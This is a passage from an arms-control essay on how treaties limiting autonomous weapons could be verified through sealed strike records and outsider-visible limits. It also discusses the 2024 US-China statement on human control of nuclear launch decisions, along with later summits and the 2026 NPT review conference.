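5. Straight afterwards, the console sends its hash and time stamp to the box on the drone.
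6. Inspectors from an international body collect the hashes on their regular visits. B keeps the records.
7. Some months later, the body asks B for the record of the attack and checks it against the hash.

The order has to come before the shot, so the check would catch a drone that fired first and got approval afterwards. The console's hash on the drone shows that the two were in contact at the time. Because that hash already exists when A complains, B can't then invent a more favorable account.

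If the drone destroys itself in the attack, as many do, nobody can collect anything from it. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the console before impact and that the console store both hashes. He admits that the rules for these weapons still need work.

A can help check whether the records are complete, because it knows when and where it lost its truck. If the inspectors hold no hash for that minute, B has to explain why. B could deny that the drone was its own, but it would have trouble doing so for dozens of attacks in a month.

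The body could also ask for records at random. If B's drones acted alone in 5 per cent of attacks, and the records of those attacks would look wrong to an expert, a sample of 60 records would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. This calculation uses the same sampling formula as for training runs.

The proposal needs no new technology. Altmann says armed forces already routinely record remote attacks, so they would have to add only the glass boxes, some common software and a way to read the hashes. He says the extra cost would be negligible compared with that of the weapons. Harack and colleagues agree that the proposal involves no speculative technology and would need only minor changes to data flows. They still call proving compliant use the most challenging of the four approaches, because of the problems that arise when somebody has to inspect the records.

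### Did a person really decide?

A record can show that someone pressed a button without showing that they made a decision. If B's computer suggests 60 targets in two minutes and the operator approves them all, the operator has had an average of two seconds for each. The records would at least show the pace, but the treaty would have to set a limit on it.

Gubrud and Altmann wanted demanding rules for this reason. They noted that American policy in 2013 required an operator to "select" the target but didn't make clear what counted as selecting. It could have meant moving a cursor to a truck or just saying "go". Under their proposal, the commander must be able to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and must hold fire if the information isn't good enough. The operator might have to take one clear action to select a target and another to attack it.

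B could also cheat more directly by letting a program work the controls and feeding the console a video of someone's hands. The glass box would then produce a valid hash of a false record. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and claim only that their method makes the evidence hard to forge. B would need to have the video ready when the drone fired, because one made afterward wouldn't match the hash. This was a serious obstacle in 2013, but it is a smaller one now that AI can generate convincing video, so inspectors would probably want to see the consoles in use.

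The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of researchers, gave policymakers a short survey of the challenges of verifying rules on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019). Harack and colleagues cite it on the technical and operational difficulty of demonstrating human control, and on concerns about schemes that rely on records.

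In a statement the same year, iPRAW made a related objection to limits on how a weapon is used. Confining a weapon to a certain area may reduce the harm it can do, but doesn't make it any more predictable inside that area. This is a problem for a treaty that lets people authorise an area instead of each target. The records could prove that an officer had approved strikes in a valley for two hours, but they wouldn't explain why the drone selected a particular truck.

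The treaty in the example avoids this by requiring a person to choose each target. Altmann likewise says in his 2024 article that a responsible person must control each attack. He doesn't respond to the panel by name, but he calls for a systematic study of how states might cheat and what could stop them.

### Who gets to see the records?

The hashes alone reveal little, but each has a timestamp, so a spy who copied the collection would see how many attacks B had made and when. Harack and colleagues suggest sending hashes in daily or weekly bundles, or combining those from many drones into one string, so that A can't work out the size of B's fleet.

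The video of 3 May shows how far B's camera can see, how B's officers make decisions and perhaps what else they knew about A's positions. Because the records reveal so much, Altmann would wait until the information no longer affected the fighting, which he thinks would take months but probably not much more than a year.

The delay leaves time for retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. If A wrongly believes on 3 May that B has broken the treaty, A may switch its own drones to autonomous mode on 4 May, and proof of B's innocence a year later wouldn't undo that. A delayed inquiry could still deter B's commanders, and Harack and colleagues think that even checks made years later might strengthen a new norm.

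Ideally a computer in a neutral data centre would check the records and report only whether B had complied. It could easily check that the order came before the shot. But Harack and colleagues expect it to be extremely difficult to write a program that can assess whether the officer had good reason to think the truck was military. Until someone does, human experts will have to watch the videos, and they will learn things that have nothing to do with the treaty.

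### Rules that an outsider can see

States could avoid much of this by regulating what is visible from outside. The simplest rule would ban all uncrewed armed vehicles. Inspectors would look for bomb bays, guns and missile fittings under the wings, without having to ask about software. Altmann thinks this would have been the best solution, but it comes too late because about 40 countries already have armed drones and about 30 develop or make them. Inspectors could also miss small civilian drones, which have no such fittings but which soldiers can arm by tying on a grenade.

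Narrower rules could still cover size, range, payload, targets or the area of use.

| Rule | How A could check it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No armed drones above a certain size | Measure drones at B's bases or after a crash | Swarms of small autonomous drones |
| Limited range | Inspect fuel tanks and batteries, and watch exercises | Autonomous attacks near the front line |
| Limited payload | Weigh the missiles and examine the fittings | Attacks on people, which need little explosive |
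| Autonomous attacks only on tanks, radars and warships | Look at what the drone hit | A tank crew that was trying to surrender |
| Autonomous attacks only at sea | Note where the attack took place | Attacks on fishing boats |
| A person chooses every target | Examine the sealed records | A person who approves whatever the computer suggests |

The limits on size, range and payload are the easiest to check, and checking them doesn't require B to show anyone its software. But they apply equally to drones in remote mode and autonomous mode, so they restrict the damage a drone can do but don't protect human control. B might also object that it would have to scrap large drones that people fly responsibly.

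Limits on targets and areas concern autonomy more directly, but they may not last in a war. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans on a weapon have generally held up better than rules that allow it in some circumstances. Attempts to allow a weapon against military targets but not near civilians have a poor record. B might keep its autonomous drones at sea for a year, then send them over land once it was losing. A would notice at once, which is useful, but that wouldn't restore the limit.

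The rule about human judgment is the only one that addresses what worries most supporters of a treaty, and it is the hardest to check. Combining a size limit with required records might work better than either alone. States could ban drones large enough to search a wide area for hours, and require sealed records for smaller ones. If B cheated on the records, the size limit would at least reduce the harm.

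Governments would also need to agree on what good judgment looks like in practice. In July 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research published a collection of scenarios that place autonomous weapons in realistic military operations (Puscas, 2026, *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*). The scenarios are meant to help governments discuss humanitarian law, but governments could also use them to decide what a record would have to contain. For each scenario, they could ask which facts the operator should have seen before ordering the attack. Inspectors could then compare a real record with the answers.

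### Why the tools from data centres help less

Inspectors can leave equipment in a data centre and come back to check it, but B's drones move around, and B doesn't want A to know where they are. If a drone regularly transmitted its hashes, the transmissions would help A to find it. The drone could store the hashes instead, but it would have to carry the memory, and on a long mission the records might not fit.

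Large numbers of weapons make this worse. Suppose B loses 200 drones a month in a war and builds 200 new ones. Inspectors would have to install and test 200 glass boxes every month, in factories that A would want to bomb. B would also know that some of its drones would end up in A's hands, so every protective device would have to keep working while A's engineers took it apart. In a data centre, an attacker would have to be an insider or get past the guards to have that kind of access to the chips.

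The drones that matter most to an inquiry are also the most likely to be missing. A drone that flies into its target is destroyed, along with any data it hadn't already transmitted, whereas a chip in a data centre is normally still there the day after it was used for something forbidden.

Secret tests in a neutral data centre can leak a little about any model, which is especially risky for a weapon. For example, A could send B's truck-recognition model pictures of trucks painted in 1,000 different patterns. If the model failed to recognise even one of them, A would know how to paint its trucks. B could insist on approving the test images, but then B could train the model to pass.

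The records avoid some of these difficulties, because nobody has to inspect the drone's design and B keeps most of the records. That makes them the most promising of the proposals, although nobody seems to have tried the complete system with real weapons. Altmann suggests developing the glass boxes in simulations and then testing them with governments. He mentions the UK-Norway Initiative as a model. In that project, British and Norwegian experts used a mock-up to practise checking the dismantling of a nuclear warhead.

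Reliable verification methods may not be enough to get countries to join a treaty. After the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, partly over doubts about verification, the government had scientists study the problem, and they produced reports in 2002 and 2012. The United States still hadn't ratified the treaty when Altmann wrote in 2024. He considers a lack of political will the main obstacle to a ban on autonomous weapons as well.

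States could start using sealed records without a treaty. Altmann proposes that a trusted intermediary hold the hashes. A state accused of an autonomous attack could then release the record, and the intermediary could confirm that it was genuine. B could clear itself of the accusation about the truck this way. If B refused to release the record, A still wouldn't know whether B was hiding an autonomous attack or only the quality of its cameras.

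## The US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have an understanding about human control of nuclear weapons that involves no inspectors or sealed records. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached it in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) uses the same words in English and lists them among the meeting's "common understandings".

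The American sentence doesn't mention AI, though the sentences around it do. The Chinese sentence mentions AI only in a separate clause about developing it for military use. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from China's state news agency Xinhua, makes the reference to AI explicit by adding "instead of AI". The two governments did not define human control. Affirming a need is a little weaker than promising to meet it, but American officials called the sentence an agreement.

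### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 to work on AI risk. Albawabh News reported that in May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, asked China and Russia to match declarations by the United States, Britain and France that only humans would make decisions about nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks that month went badly. Later that year, China declined to sign a document with similar language at a conference in Seoul, according to a reporter speaking in Lima.

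In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asks Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, why China had changed its mind. He replies only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was one. He later told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The Lima statement may have seemed safer to them because it didn't limit anything China wanted to build.

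### What remains of it under Trump

Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurances from the incoming Trump administration. He urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue on AI, but told the Los Angeles Times that they hadn't seemed particularly interested. In May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the two presidents reaffirm the commitment. Neither government appears to have withdrawn it or repeated it in writing.

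Trump and Xi may have agreed on something broader in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would presumably include a nuclear attack. But "involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who approves whatever a computer recommends is involved without being in control.

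VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should keep AI under human control but doesn't mention military decisions. Trump and Xi did agree to a written declaration with President Putin of Russia that day. Its text, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), includes a promise of dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

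In addition to the presidents' statement, a US defence law of December 2024 declares that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. China has no public equivalent.

### The launch decision and what comes before it

A government that believes it is under nuclear attack goes through roughly these steps:

1. Satellites and radars detect what may be missiles.
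2. Officers and computers judge whether the attack is real.
3. Military staff prepare a choice of responses.
4. The head of government decides.
5. The order goes out, and crews launch the missiles.

The Lima statement clearly covers step 4. It probably also covers step 5, at least in barring a computer from launching without an order. It doesn't mention the first three steps, so a state could let AI do nearly all the work in those steps and still claim to comply. The United States had gone further in 2022, when it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends that promise to early warning and planning.

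The steps before a launch decision can matter more than the decision itself. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm and told his superiors so. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have decided what to do, so humans would have kept control in the sense of the Lima statement. But they would have had false information and only minutes to question it.

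Some invented numbers show how misleading a good warning system can be. Suppose it detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year. The share of alarms that are real is

0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.1) ≈ 1 per cent.

A president who hears only that the system catches 99 per cent of attacks could easily think the alarm is almost certainly real. A missile from the other side of the world takes about half an hour to arrive, and detection and briefing use up much of that time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

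AI could also make early warning safer. A program that compared data from many sensors might identify a false alarm sooner and give leaders more time. Governments therefore have good reasons to use AI for this purpose, and a ban on that use would have been much harder to agree on than the sentence from Lima.

### Why outsiders can't check

To confirm that no computer program could order an American launch, Chinese inspectors would have to trace every route by which an order can reach a missile crew, including the backups for use if Washington is destroyed. They would also need to know how crews recognise a genuine order and who takes over if the president is dead. An enemy with that information could try to cut the routes, imitate an order or kill everyone entitled to give one.

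In Coe and Vaynman's terms, verifying the promise would require far more access than either state could safely allow. Even if they did allow it, a government could install a different program after the inspectors left, the same software update problem that Harack and colleagues describe for drones.

Checking after the event doesn't help either. Inspectors can sample sealed records of drone strikes because wars produce many strikes, but there are no nuclear attacks to sample, and an inquiry after one would come too late to prevent the damage. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding.

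Spies and defectors are the remaining possibility, but they may be slow. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an attack killed its leaders. Once someone switched it on in a crisis, it would look for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it could still reach the high command. If it couldn't, it would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. The public learned about Perimeter only in 1993, from an American researcher who had talked to Soviet insiders. Their accounts indicate that people would have made the final decision, but outsiders had no way to confirm this while the Soviet Union existed.

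### Why make the promise anyway?

When cheating has almost no chance of being detected, the expected penalty is also close to zero, so a state will keep the promise only if it has nothing to gain by breaking it.

That was probably true of both governments in 2024. Few leaders want a computer to be able to start a nuclear war without them. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons. A month before Lima, the Biden administration had prohibited using AI to get around launch protocols, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). The Chinese Communist Party insists on tight control of the army, and automatic launches would weaken that control.

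Fear that the other side will cheat is also less of a problem for this commitment than for a limit on training. The United States might fall behind if it kept to a training limit while China secretly trained a forbidden model. Americans would be in more danger if China secretly automated its launches, but automating US launches wouldn't make them safer.

The exception is a state that fears an attack on its leaders. An automatic system could guarantee retaliation even if they were killed, and two American defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United States should consider one. China could be more tempted to build one because its arsenal is smaller. The Pentagon says China is also working towards being able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles land, which would leave its leaders less time to decide. A state would therefore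 have most reason to break the promise when it feared a surprise attack.

The promise required very little of either state. Neither had to dismantle anything, admit inspectors or stop using AI for early warning. The text was also too vague to cause them much trouble later.

Another reason Sullivan gave was that the two countries had to "start somewhere" with basic principles. He saw a long-term danger if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on anything in either field. Chatham House credits the statement with reducing concerns about automated launches and with showing that major powers could agree on the subject. The second claim is more convincing, because a government that planned to automate its launches could have issued the same statement, which makes the statement weak evidence about any country's command systems.

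### Do unverified promises change anything?

Promises without verification sometimes affect what countries do. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. There was no treaty or inspection system, but both countries withdrew thousands of weapons. The United States later complained that Russia hadn't done everything it had promised. Both leaders wanted the weapons removed, partly because the Soviet Union was breaking up, so the promises probably helped each go further than it would have alone.

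In 1998, the United States and China made a promise more like the Lima one when they agreed not to aim nuclear missiles at each other. Crews can change a missile's target within minutes, and the other side can't see them do it. The agreement improved relations a little at the time but did almost nothing to limit what either state could do in a war.

Neither government is publicly known to have dropped a plan for automation because of the Lima statement, and only such a case would show that the statement changed behaviour. The statement could still have a smaller effect inside each government, since an official who opposes automating part of the command system can point out that the president has ruled it out.

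The statement doesn't seem to have led to much further diplomacy. It was unclear at the time whether talks or action would follow, according to a Reuters report on ThePrint. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal". The Trump administration did take up AI talks with China a year and a half later, but the Los Angeles Times attributes this to alarm over Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic. If that is right, the talks might have resumed without the Lima agreement.

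### Russia and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Other countries have tried to turn these national statements into a common rule. In autumn 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee that pressed nuclear-armed states to maintain human control over their nuclear command, control and communications, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026).

The next attempt came in April and May 2026, at the review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty has 191 members, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and its conferences decide by consensus. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* quotes a draft that called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons. Many states supported such language, and Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*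 reports that several wanted it to mention decisions on nuclear use explicitly.

Russia called the reference unnecessary, and the conference president's next draft left it out. IndepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone had opposed the passage on AI in nuclear command. Sethi and Samudra blame the nuclear-armed states more generally, but the only objection they describe is Russia's. The conference worked by consensus, so one objection was enough to block the passage. The United States evidently didn't consider it essential, since it said it had been prepared to accept the final draft, which no longer mentioned human control.

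The conference then failed, mainly because of a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). The human-control passage would therefore not have been adopted even if Russia had accepted it.

Russia's objection still suggests that it saw some disadvantage in promising human control, since otherwise it would have had little reason to refuse. It may have disliked the precedent of other states telling it how to run its nuclear forces, or it may want to keep some automation in systems like Perimeter. Its public statements don't make clear which.

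### What the two countries could tell each other

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make a rival's behaviour easier to understand. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the final NPT draft contained more on such measures than the first, including crisis communications and discussions of new technologies. Nuclear states apparently find it easier to agree to discuss AI than to accept a rule on it.

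| Measure | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange doctrine on AI in nuclear command | Whether both states mean the same thing by human control | Whether their forces follow the doctrine |
| Describe safeguards against false warnings | Which errors a state has prepared for | Whether the safeguards work and are always in use |
| Share assessments of each other's AI systems | What each side fears, so that the other can correct mistakes | Whether the corrections are true |
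| Rehearse a response to an AI error | Whom each side would call, and how long it would take | What leaders would do in a real crisis |

An exchange of doctrine would be most useful if it covered the steps the Lima statement omits. Each government could answer the same questions, such as whether AI may recommend a launch and whether a person must look at the original sensor data before an alarm reaches the president. The answers might be false, but a refusal to answer would at least show where the two countries disagree.

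Chatham House proposes that the United States and China exchange assessments. For example, the United States could explain why it thinks a certain Chinese AI system makes escalation more likely, and China could say what the Americans had misunderstood. Chatham House also suggests adding AI-caused emergencies to the two countries' crisis protocols and exercises. The new incident channel could then be used for nuclear matters.

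These measures are more realistic than a treaty because none of them requires China to discuss the size of its arsenal, which it has consistently refused to do in three-way talks with the United States and Russia. The three countries could discuss them in the dialogue on nuclear risks that their presidents promised in November, though it has no timetable.

Describing a safeguard in detail can show an adversary how to exploit it. If China told the United States that it never treats an alarm as real until both a satellite and a radar confirm it, the United States would know that blinding either one might delay Chinese retaliation. A general description would be safer and could still be useful. In 1962 an American defence official spoke publicly about the electronic locks being fitted to American nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The Soviet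 Union could copy the idea even though it had no way to check whether the American locks worked.
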